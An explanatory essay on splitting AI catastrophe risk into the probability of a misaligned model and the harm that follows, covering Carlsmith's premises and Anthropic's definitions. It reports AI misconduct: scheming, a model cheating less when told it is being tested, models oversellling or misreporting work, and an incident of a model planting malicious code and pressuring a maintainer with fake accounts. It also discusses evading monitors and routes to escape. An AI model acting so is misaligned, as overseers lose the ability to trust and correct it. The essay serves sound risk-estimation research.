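# Two-step estimates of AI risk: the probability of a misaligned model and the harm that follows

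## What does it mean to split AI risk into two probabilities?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, a process that adjusts billions of numbers in the program until its outputs score well on examples and tasks. Nobody writes that behaviour line by line, and developers can work out only a little of it from the numbers. After training, the developer deploys the model for use by its own staff or by customers. A misaligned model is one that comes out of training disposed to act against what its developers and users legitimately intend, though some writers define the term more narrowly than others.

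Many estimates of catastrophic risk from AI multiply two numbers: the probability that a developer trains and deploys a misaligned model, and the probability of catastrophe if that happens. The split is appealing partly because undivided estimates vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, with an expert forecast of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Some of the gap exists because the forecasts cover different events and dates. But the totals alone don't show whether the forecasters disagree about how likely misaligned models are, about how much damage such models could do, or about dangers that involve no misaligned model.

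### The identity and the term it leaves out

The multiplication rests on a basic rule of probability:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

"Misaligned" here means the event that a developer trains and deploys a misaligned model, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first factor, P(misaligned), is the probability of that event. The second factor, P(catastrophe | misaligned), also called conditional harm, is the probability of catastrophe if that event happens, under stated conditions of use. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds whatever the numbers are.

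In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of a misaligned model and a 5% chance of catastrophe if there is one. The chance of both is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. Out of 200 equally likely futures, 20 contain the misaligned model, and one of those 20 ends in catastrophe.

That 0.5% is the probability of a catastrophe *with* a misaligned model in the picture. The probability of catastrophe as such has another term:

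P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned) + P(not misaligned) × P(catastrophe | not misaligned)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe without any misaligned model is 2%. The added term is then 90% × 2% = 1.8%, and the total is 2.3%. Treating the 0.5% as the whole risk would understate it by a factor of more than four.

A model can cause serious harm without being misaligned, for example by helping a user build a weapon as asked or by making a mistake. Two-factor estimates usually exclude such cases, and the careful ones state this openly. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) leaves out scenarios that do not centre on misaligned systems seeking power, such as those in which AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways. Anthropic (2025), assessing its model Claude Opus 4, excluded threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role, and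 the threat model in its April 2026 risk update excludes both intentional misuse and "honest mistakes".

The excluded term may well be the larger one. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. AI systems that pursue unintended goals are one of many concerns in the survey; dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons all rank among the five with the most severe expected harms. The percentages cannot be added up, since one disaster could fall under several areas. They are also much higher than the 0.3% by 2030 from the other expert forecast, probably because the two groups took "catastrophe" to mean different events.

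### A credence about one fact, and a rate over many occasions

The two factors are different kinds of probability. Once training has ended, a given model either is disposed to act against its developers' intentions or is not, though borderline cases depend on the definition. The fact is settled even if nobody knows it, like the result of a coin toss hidden under someone's hand. A 10% probability that this model is misaligned therefore reflects the estimator's ignorance. It is a credence, or degree of belief, and good enough evidence would move it towards 0 or 100%.

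Even someone who knew for certain that the model was misaligned could not say whether a catastrophe would follow. That depends on which tasks people give the model, what it can access while doing them, whether a monitoring system catches the first bad action, and a good deal of luck. These chances recur throughout the model's use, so the second factor resembles a failure rate, or how often a system fails per use or per unit of time.

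Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a clear example of such a rate. Let M be a given model, x an input drawn from a distribution D, and C a detector that recognises actions leading to large-scale harm. The rate is the probability that C flags the action M(x). Because M is fixed, this probability does not include uncertainty about which model the developer has built.

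The second factor depends on both the risk per use and the number of uses. If each use carries an independent chance r of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n uses is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r were one in 20 million, for example, the chance would be about 5% over a million uses and about 39% over ten million. So a 5% conditional probability of harm means little without the number of uses it covers. The second factor also differs from a failure rate because nobody knows r, so an actual estimate reflects both chance and ignorance. In addition, a model that waits for an opportunity to cause harm would break the assumption that uses are independent.

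The same pairing arises in nuclear safety. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which has two separate channels that can each shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs on about 100,000 lines of software. No one could plausibly claim that much code was faultless, so the requirement was a failure rate of at most one per thousand demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so much simpler that an engineer might claim it has no design faults. Confidence in that claim is naturally expressed as a probability that the channel is imperfect. Imperfection is a "global" property of the design, whereas a failure of the primary channel is an event on one particular demand.

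Littlewood and Rushby also distinguish "uncertainty in the world", such as how a fair coin will land, from "uncertainty about the world", such as doubt over whether the coin is fair. They interpret the probability of imperfection, like the probability of failure, as uncertainty in the world. They imagine the secondary channel as a random draw from all the designs that the same development process could have produced, though they admit that this interpretation comes less easily. An AI developer could similarly ask what share of models would be misaligned if it ran the same training process many times. That share would be a frequency, but the probability that the particular model it deploys is misaligned would still be a credence.

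### A thousand copies of one model

The distinction starts to matter once a developer runs many copies of the model. A trained model is a file, and every copy runs from the same one. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the credence that the model is misaligned is 10%. Then there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 copies are misaligned and a 90% chance that none are. The expected number of misaligned copies is 100, but neither outcome produces that number.

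By contrast, a factory might make 1,000 units, each with an independent 10% chance of a defect. The expected number of defective units is again 100, but this time the actual number will be close to it. The figures below are for these two illustrative cases.

| | 1,000 copies of one model | 1,000 separately made units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number bad | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 300 | about 9.5 |
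| Chance that none is bad | 90% | practically zero |
| Chance that more than 150 are bad | 10% | less than one in a million |

A safeguard that can cope with 150 bad units will practically always be enough for the factory. With the copies, there is a 10% chance that all of them are bad and the safeguard fails; otherwise it isn't needed. Harm that requires several hundred bad units acting together is practically impossible in the factory but has a 10% chance of being possible with the copies. Someone who inspects 20 units from the factory line has an 88% chance of finding at least one defect. Someone who inspects 20 copies of the model is examining the same object 20 times, which helps only to the extent that each examination tries something new.

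Treating misalignment as a single switch, on or off in every copy, is a simplification, because a model might behave as intended on nearly all inputs and go badly wrong on a few. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gives about a 90% probability to the claim that today's AIs already strike a reasonable balance between developers' and users' intentions on the vast majority of inputs, and says the rare exceptions alone could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt leaned towards the view that most of the risk comes from AIs with consistent large-scale unintended goals, and that rare lapses raise the chance of ending up with such AIs. On RohanS's view, the flaw is still either in all 1,000 copies or in none, but only the copies that meet a triggering input act on it, so the number misbehaving on a given day depends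 on the inputs as well as the model.

When there are several developers, "a misaligned model" needs a more precise definition. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a discussion in which the premise "alignment is hard" had two meanings at once: that at least one advanced system somewhere is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable probability of being misaligned. The probabilities of these two outcomes can differ widely. If ten developers each build one model, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned model is about 65%. If all ten use the same method, so that either all the models are misaligned or none are, the chance stays at 10%.

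### Why people split the estimate

The simplest reason to split the estimate is that the two probabilities require different evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Claude Opus 4 poses very low risk, partly because it finds, with moderate confidence in each case, that the model lacks consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it cannot reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. An audit of the model's behavior across many situations provides evidence about its goals, while a test in which it must complete a harmful side task without getting caught provides evidence about what it could do if its goals were bad. For each route to catastrophe, the report then states how much reassurance comes from the model's capabilities, its goals and propensities, Anthropic's ability to detect and respond, and factors specific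 to that route. Sorting the evidence this way was useful even though Anthropic did not multiply any probabilities and its staff could not agree on a precise one.

The two probabilities depend on different evidence, so they tend to need different experts. People who study training and look inside models are best placed to judge whether a model is misaligned. Security engineers and the people who run the systems it might attack are better placed to judge how far a misaligned model would get. A later version of Anthropic's 2026 risk update makes this split, with one overall assessment for alignment and another for monitoring and security.

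Remedies divide in much the same way. Better training lowers the chance of a misaligned model, while tighter access and closer monitoring lower the harm such a model could do. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps autonomous misalignment as a separate variable because merging distinct mechanisms of harm would obscure their different causes and opportunities for intervention. Halving either number in the example lowers the product from 0.5% to 0.25%, but one may be much harder to halve than the other.

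Splitting the estimate also reveals disagreements that don't show up in a single number. Two forecasters might both put the risk at 0.5%, but one thinks the model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and a 5% chance of causing harm if it is, while the other puts these probabilities at 1% and 50%. If a test then shows conclusively that the model is misaligned, the first forecaster's estimate of the risk rises to 5% and the second's to 50%, and only the second is likely to want the model switched off immediately.

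Splitting the risk this way doesn't make the probabilities easier to estimate. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 uses a longer product, with a further factor for the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls that factoring an "accounting identity" that is true, and would be useful if anyone could measure its terms. The calculation also requires the probability of catastrophe *given* a misaligned model, and a security team that wasn't asked to assume the model is misaligned may estimate a different probability.

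Two estimates can depend on each other even when each is well defined. In Littlewood and Rushby's setting, assessors who see the complex channel fail a test may doubt that its developers understood the requirements, and therefore lose some confidence in the simple channel too. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, consider an assessor's beliefs about two such numbers unlikely to be independent, and they quote the statistician William Kruskal's advice, "Do not multiply lightly." An estimate of AI risk faces the same difficulty when it multiplies a first factor estimated by one group of people by a second factor estimated by another.

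## What counts as a misaligned model, and do both factors use the same definition?

The multiplication rule holds only if "misaligned" covers the same class of models in P(misaligned) as in P(catastrophe | misaligned). This has to be checked before asking whether the two factors depend on each other. If one group estimates the probability of class A and another estimates the harm from class B, the product generally isn't the probability of anything. The mistake is easy to make because people who work on AI safety use "misaligned" for classes of very different sizes.

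### Narrow and broad uses of the word

The narrowest definition in common use covers only models that scheme, meaning that they have long-term goals of their own and behave well while people are watching so that they can act on those goals later. Anthropic's April 2026 case for its model Claude Mythos Preview concerned something close to this. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the company argued that its assessment would probably have detected the problem if the model were "coherently misaligned", meaning roughly that it consistently pursued a bad goal.

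Other models cheat without scheming. They use illegitimate means to succeed at the current task, and need not have a goal that outlasts it. In cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of them a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen says he thinks recent events partly vindicate an older worry that strongly training a system to achieve outcomes tends to make it misaligned. He also thinks his own circle of researchers had focused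 somewhat too much on schemers and deception.

The broadest definition of misalignment covers any undesirable disposition. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. Its examples range from a model that misses the context and tells someone to walk to a car wash to one that lies in pursuit of a deeper goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also uses the word for everyday faults, such as overselling work, failing to mention problems and claiming to have finished when the model clearly hasn't. Under this definition, the first factor, the probability that a model is misaligned, is already close to 100% for today's models. But someone could agree that models have all these faults and still put the chance that a particular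 model is a schemer at only 2%.

Public disclosures are also mostly evidence about the broad class. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Reports like these are strong evidence that models misbehave but much weaker evidence of scheming, since a competent schemer would try to avoid detection.

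### A strict class and a broad class

Some illustrative numbers show how much the choice matters. The strict class contains only schemers, with a credence of 2% and a conditional harm of 40%. The broad class contains models with any undesirable disposition, including schemers, with a credence of 30%. The non-schemers in the broad class account for the other 28% and have a conditional harm of 0.5%.

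Schemers contribute 2% × 40% = 0.8%. The other members add 28% × 0.5% = 0.14%, so the total for the broad class is 0.94%. Dividing by the 30% credence gives the broad class a second factor of about 3.1%. The same figure comes out as a weighted average, because schemers make up one-fifteenth of the class:

(1/15) × 40% + (14/15) × 0.5% ≈ 3.1%

There are four ways to pair these first and second factors.

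| First factor | Second factor | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, 2% | Strict, 40% | 0.8% |
| Broad, 30% | Broad, 3.1% | 0.94% |
| Broad, 30% | Strict, 40% | 12% |
| Strict, 2% | Broad, 3.1% | about 0.06% |

The two matched pairings differ by 0.14 percentage points, which is the risk from misaligned models that don't scheme. Both products are correct, but for different events. Against the broad total of 0.94%, the mismatched 12% is about 13 times too high and the mismatched 0.06% is 15 times too low, and checking the multiplication would not reveal either error.

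A real estimate could plausibly go wrong in either direction. The 12% could arise if alignment researchers based the first factor on observed misbehaviour, which is evidence about the broad class. Security engineers might then base the second on tests in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without getting caught, as a schemer would. The 0.06% could arise if assessors looked for hidden long-term goals, found none and settled on 2%. A colleague might then estimate the harm from past incidents, in which misbehaving models usually did little damage.

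The choice of class also determines how useful the split is. If the class includes every model, the first factor is 100% and the second is just the total risk. If it includes only models that will cause a catastrophe, the same problem arises with the factors swapped. A useful class lies somewhere between, and its members should be about equally dangerous. The broad class falls far short of this, since some of its members are 80 times as dangerous as others.

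### Anthropic's definitions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section of definitions that starts from something smaller than a model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central one in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Misalignment is "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context, and a computation has to meet two conditions to count:

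- A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave.
- It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

The definition doesn't require anyone to be able to observe the computation. To understand it fully, the reasonable person might need tools for reading a network's internals that don't exist yet. Scheming within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network and produces one small piece of text, counts even if the text looks harmless.

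The report then sorts misalignment along several lines. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, they are:

- Coherent or incoherent. Coherent misalignment serves some goal or set of preferences that the developer disfavours.
- Pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so it should show up during training or evaluation. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough for both to miss it.
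- Known or unknown. A form of misalignment is known if there is reason to think it likely exists.
- Naturally emerging or engineered. Engineered misalignment is there because a person or an AI put it there on purpose.
- Severe or not. Severe misalignment could contribute to one of the eight routes to catastrophe that the report examines, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control.

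A model that schemes is coherently misaligned by this standard. A model that habitually cheats might be too, since a high score is also a goal. Mowshowitz doesn't expect any mind at current levels of capability to be fully coherent, so he assumes the standard is loose, like calling a person coherent when they act strategically most of the time.

Two of the distinctions don't describe the model alone. Whether misalignment is known depends on the estimator's evidence, and a disposition moves from unknown to known when someone finds it, even though the model hasn't changed. For a known form, the first factor is high by definition, so nearly all the reassurance has to come from the second. "Unknown" includes both flaws that could well exist and flaws that the developer thinks highly unlikely. Mowshowitz sees a big difference between the two and would like the definition to also reflect how surprising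 a flaw would be.

Whether misalignment counts as severe depends partly on its consequences, because the definition refers to routes to catastrophe. An estimate of the probability of *severe* misalignment therefore already excludes the harmless cases, so the second factor must be the harm from severe misalignment, not misalignment in general. Otherwise the estimate repeats the 0.06% error. Mowshowitz also worries that definitions tied to a fixed list of routes encourage people to treat those routes as the only threats that matter.

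He likes the central definition but would replace "constitution" with a term that also covers other developers' specifications. He would also require the reasonable person to find the computation unjustified on reflection, since there can be good reasons to break a rule and sometimes every available option breaks one. Some cases will remain contested under any wording. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini propose a third category, "debatable alignment", alongside alignment and misalignment, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026).

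The definitions also differ on honest mistakes. Anthropic excludes them, while CSIS counts at least some, as the car-wash example shows. Mowshowitz relays Nate Soares's point that an AI that isn't itself misaligned could produce a misaligned system by being careless when it starts up other agents or trains a new model. Mowshowitz adds that the harm was mostly incidental in the recent OpenAI incidents that led up to a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Estimating the first factor from Anthropic's definition and the second from a list of such incidents would again mix two classes.

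### When the narrow context is "not being tested"

The first factor is the probability that a *model* is misaligned, but Anthropic's definition applies to computations. One could call a model misaligned if it would perform a severe misaligned computation in some context that it will encounter in use. Testers' chances of finding such a model would then depend on how often that context comes up.

Suppose testers try 10,000 inputs drawn from the same mix as real use. A model that misbehaves on one input in 100 will do so about 100 times and has practically no chance of a clean record. A model that misbehaves on one input in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of a clean record, yet it will misbehave about ten times in a million real uses. The terms "pervasive" and "context-dependent" describe the first and second models well.

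Mowshowitz's main objection is that the calculation fails if the model can tell tests from real use. The narrow context in which it misbehaves could be when it is confident that it is in neither training nor an evaluation. More tests of the same kind would then be useless, because none would trigger the misbehaviour. Outside the laboratory, that context might not be narrow at all, since it could include nearly everything the model does. Such a model is context-dependent in that testing misses the problem, but pervasive in that the problem affects a broad range of inputs. The definitions assume that a problem this broad would show up in testing.

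The label matters because Anthropic considers safeguards "likely" to limit the harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive. A model that behaves well only under test could therefore get the more reassuring rating while misbehaving in most of its real work. Monitoring real use would give Anthropic many chances to catch such a model, which supports its rating, and Mowshowitz himself sees value in properly monitored pilot use within the company. But monitoring helps only if the model can't also tell when it is being monitored. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

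Mowshowitz suggests that a model could also be triggered by having enough leverage to gain a lot from misbehaving. It would then misbehave on very few inputs, but they would be the ones where it could do the most damage. For reasons like this, he thinks context-dependent misalignment could be even more dangerous than pervasive misalignment, and he doubts that the distinction between the two is a natural one.

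One experiment in the August report shows how strongly context can matter. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward, meaning the score it receives for each task. When the context suggested a reward or a grader, the trained model more often did whatever would raise its score, including in ways its training had not specifically covered. Without those cues, it still looked fairly well aligned. It cheated at a high rate on a test called ImpossibleCode, but significantly less when the setup presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the evaluation called for holding back. The same change in setup made no significant difference to how often the model cheated before the extra training.

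An auditor who announced the purpose of the test would have formed a better opinion of this model than one who did not. Anthropic gives a related warning on its Alignment Science Blog that how much a bad audit result should change anyone's view of deployment risk depends partly on whether the model behaves the same way outside the audit. It is more accurate to say that the reward-seeking model chases the score when it thinks there is a grader than to call it simply aligned or misaligned. With that description, whoever estimates the second factor can next look into how much of the model's real work looks graded.

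### Dividing misaligned models into types

A yes-or-no category can work for a property that comes in degrees, provided that both factors use the same cut-off. In the example above, widening the category from schemers to models with any undesirable disposition multiplied the first factor by 15 and divided the second by nearly 13, so the product rose only from 0.8% to 0.94%. But a single category hides the differences between its members. The broad category's conditional harm of 3.1% is a weighted average of 40% for schemers and 0.5% for the rest.

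The remedy is to divide the class into types that don't overlap, estimate both factors for each type, and add up the products:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = Σ P(type) × P(catastrophe | type)

The table below keeps the illustrative totals and splits the non-schemers into two types.

| Type | Credence | Conditional harm | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemes for long-term goals | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
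| Cheats to succeed at tasks | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Has some other undesirable disposition | 20% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| All misaligned models | 30% | 3.1% | 0.94% |

Because each row has its own label, it is much harder to pair one type's credence with another type's harm. Being told only that "the model is misaligned" is hard to act on, because the risk depends on which rows that covers. If it means only that the model belongs somewhere in the table, the risk rises from 0.94% to 3.1%. If it means the model schemes, the risk is 40%, and if it means the model has only some minor bad habit, the risk falls to 0.3%.

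The types must not overlap, but in practice they easily do, because a schemer might also cheat. One solution is to put each model in the most dangerous type that fits. Catching a model cheating then doesn't show which row it belongs in. If schemers cheated as visibly as ordinary cheats, and no other models did, a model caught cheating would have a 2 in 10 chance of being a schemer, and the risk would be 20% × 40% + 80% × 1% = 8.8%. A careful schemer would avoid visible cheating, so the true figure should be lower, though still above the 1% for ordinary cheats.

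Anthropic's August report uses a partition of this kind, with separate terms for known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. A model that misbehaves only when it puts a very low probability on being tested would need its own row, or at least a rule that assigns it to the same row in both factors. Contested cases could also have a row. Each extra row adds two numbers to estimate, often with very little evidence, so a type is worth splitting only when its members differ a lot in how dangerous they are. Splitting the 20% row in the table could hardly change the overall estimate, since the whole row contributes 0.06%.

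A model that lapses rarely can also help to produce one that is consistently misaligned. In his reply to RohanS, Owen Cotton-Barratt wondered whether rare lapses multiply the chance of ending up with consistently misaligned AIs by more than two, and guessed without much confidence that they don't. A factor of two matters because half of the resulting risk would then be due to lapses. An estimator can count that harm under the model that lapsed or under its successor, but not both.

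A model may become misaligned after training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that previously aligned AIs might adopt misaligned goals in some contexts during use, and that this is the most plausible near-term route to consistent, adversarial misalignment. If so, some copies of a model could become misaligned while others stay aligned, even though all started from the same weights. The probability of a misaligned model would then have to cover the whole period of use, and the estimate of the harm that follows would have to assume the same period.

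## How have forecasters of AI catastrophe used the split?

Forecasters have seldom used exactly two numbers. The best-known estimate that separates misalignment from its consequences is the product of six probabilities. It comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote in April 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

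### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over humans would let them do. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

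| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems meet inputs on which they do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
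| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low or high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

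In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without attaching new numbers to the premises. Several different changes of mind could bring the total to about 10%. He could have decided that misaligned systems are more dangerous than he had thought, and raised premise 5 alone from 40% to about 78%. Or he could have become certain that powerful systems are coming, which would raise the first two premises to 100% and, leaving the rest unchanged, give 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%.

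### Where the first factor ends

Premise 4 belongs partly to each factor, so grouping the first three premises and the last three, which gives 20.8% × 24.7%, doesn't match the two factors exactly. Premise 3 is only a comparison of how hard two kinds of system are to build, and it could be true even if nobody ever deployed a misaligned one. For premise 4 to hold, a misaligned system has to be deployed, it has to meet inputs that set off its power-seeking, and the damage has to pass $1 trillion. Deployment belongs to the first factor and the damage to the second. The inputs could go in either, depending on the definition of a misaligned model.

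Carlsmith's reasons for the 65% are mixed in the same way. If premises 2 and 3 are true, developers are probably building misaligned systems that some of them will be tempted to deploy. But smaller failures might prompt people to act in time, and the systems might not be capable of so much damage.

The table shows three ways to divide his chain. The middle row needs an invented number, a 90% chance that somebody deploys a misaligned system if premises 1 to 3 are true. The other part of premise 4 then has a probability of about 72%.

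| Where the first factor ends | First factor | Second factor | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before premise 4 | 20.8% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| Partway through premise 4, at deployment | 18.7% | 27.4% | 5.1% |
| After premise 4 | 13.5% | 38% | 5.1% |

The product is correct as long as both factors come from the same row. Multiplying 20.8% from the first row by 38% from the last leaves out premise 4 and gives 7.9%. Multiplying 13.5% from the last row by 24.7% from the first counts premise 4 twice and gives 3.3%.

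In premise 3, Carlsmith counts a system as misaligned only if it would seek power on inputs it would actually encounter in deployment, so the label depends on the system's circumstances as well as its goals. A developer could therefore make a model "practically" aligned, without changing the model, by keeping it away from every input that would make it seek power. This safeguard would lower the first factor, the probability that the model is misaligned, although most people would expect it to lower the second.

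*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a similar argument differently. Its appendix matches Carlsmith's premises to separate claims that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, that some of these will seek power, and that this will permanently disempower humanity. If having misaligned goals is enough to count as misaligned, exposure to inputs moves entirely into the second factor. This makes the boundary between the two factors clearer, but the misaligned class then includes systems that would never meet an input on which they did harm, which lowers the average conditional harm for the class.

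Carlsmith also offers a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The 35% is the probability that aligned systems are much harder to build, without assuming strong incentives to build APS systems. The 20% is the probability that misaligned systems are deployed and go on to cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives something close to a two-factor estimate, 22.75% × 20% ≈ 4.6%, although the second factor combines deployment with harm.

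### Two credences of 25% in scheming

Other work estimates only something like the first factor. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, puts a probability of about 25% on scheming, meaning that a model performs well in training in substantial part because it expects this to help it, or other AIs, gain power later. The estimate applies only to models that are coherently goal-directed, somewhat better than human level, and aware of their own situation, including how their developers are training them. It also assumes baseline training methods, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of data and then learns from human ratings of its work on varied, long, real-world tasks.

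His main reason for worry is that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to perform well, whereas the goals that produce the same performance without scheming are much more specific. On the other hand, a schemer has to spend effort working out how training serves its long-term plans, which may reduce its performance, and training might change its goals anyway. He thinks the risk grows with more powerful models, which would be better able to escape or take over.

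None of this covers whether anyone will build such a model, deploy it or fail to contain it. With a hypothetical 60% chance that a developer builds one by some date, the chance of a schemer in training by then would be 60% of 25%, or 15%. Multiplying the 25% by the 24.7% from the 2021 chain would be a mistake, because the 25% is for one model in training, while the 24.7% is for the combined actions of all deployed power-seeking systems and already includes the chance that anyone deploys one.

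Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), also estimates about 25%, for the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete. This estimate is conditional on a level of capability and assumes whatever training method developers are using by then. If every developer adopted a new, easy way to train against scheming, Greenblatt's estimate should fall, but Carlsmith's shouldn't, because it assumes baseline training.

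### A model built on the six premises

Martin, Chrisman and Englander turned Carlsmith's chain into the interactive model that prompted the earlier discussion of what "alignment is hard" means. Users enter their own six probabilities and compare them with those of the researchers Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 9.15%, but their answers varied enormously, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown at all. Users can also give weight to broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of extinction. The model can replace each single number with a spread of values, as the essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk* does.

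A workshop on the model found that premise 3 merges scenarios that estimates of the later premises have to keep separate. Aligned systems might be so hard to build that every advanced system is misaligned, or careful developers might have built aligned ones and be using them for defence while a reckless competitor deploys something dangerous. There might have been alarming failures and a strong response, or one system might have improved too quickly for anyone to respond. Estimating premise 4 means judging the chance of large-scale damage in each scenario and weighting it by how likely that scenario is. Premise 5 then requires new weights, because the scenarios in which damage was more likely become more probable once it has happened.

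To illustrate the effect, suppose premises 1 to 3 are true and there is a 50% chance that aligned systems exist alongside the misaligned ones.

| | No aligned systems | Some aligned systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weight | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 40% |
| Weight once the damage has happened | 69% | 31% |
| Chance that the damage leads to disempowerment | 55% | 5% |

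The average chance of damage is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's figure for premise 4. With the updated weights, the chance of disempowerment is just under 40%, close to his figure for premise 5. An estimator who kept the initial weights would get 30%, and the final product would drop from 5.1% to 3.9%. The 40% is an average over worlds with very different chances of disempowerment, so a reader who learned that good defensive AI existed would use the 5% for that world instead.

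Several workshop participants suggested splitting premise 3 into the likelihood of building misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also found the $1 trillion threshold poorly suited to some routes to takeover. A system that gained control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never cause a visible disaster of that size on the way.

### A seventeenfold disagreement

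Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of AI catastrophe, reviewed the report, put his own numbers into the three-premise version, and got 77% (Soares 2021, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
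| Aligned ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The two men differ a little about when powerful AI will arrive, a good deal about alignment, and most about what happens once someone has deployed a misaligned system. Splitting their estimates into steps makes this comparison possible.

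Soares gives two reasons for his 95%. He thinks few systems could cause $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so humanity would usually not recover from the first such disaster. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before humans regained control, he would expect research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might have that effect but thought the event very unlikely, because the AI would have to be capable enough to kill that many people but not capable enough to stop humans from regaining control.

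The ratios may partly reflect different definitions, since Soares used his own, broader concept of AI systems worth worrying about. He suspected that some of the disagreement shown in the third row belonged in the second, because he imagined a scarier class of deployed systems.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method. He worried that Carlsmith's numbers were mostly an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had named the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits this fallacy when they list several stages that lead to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply the probabilities, and get a figure that is much too small.

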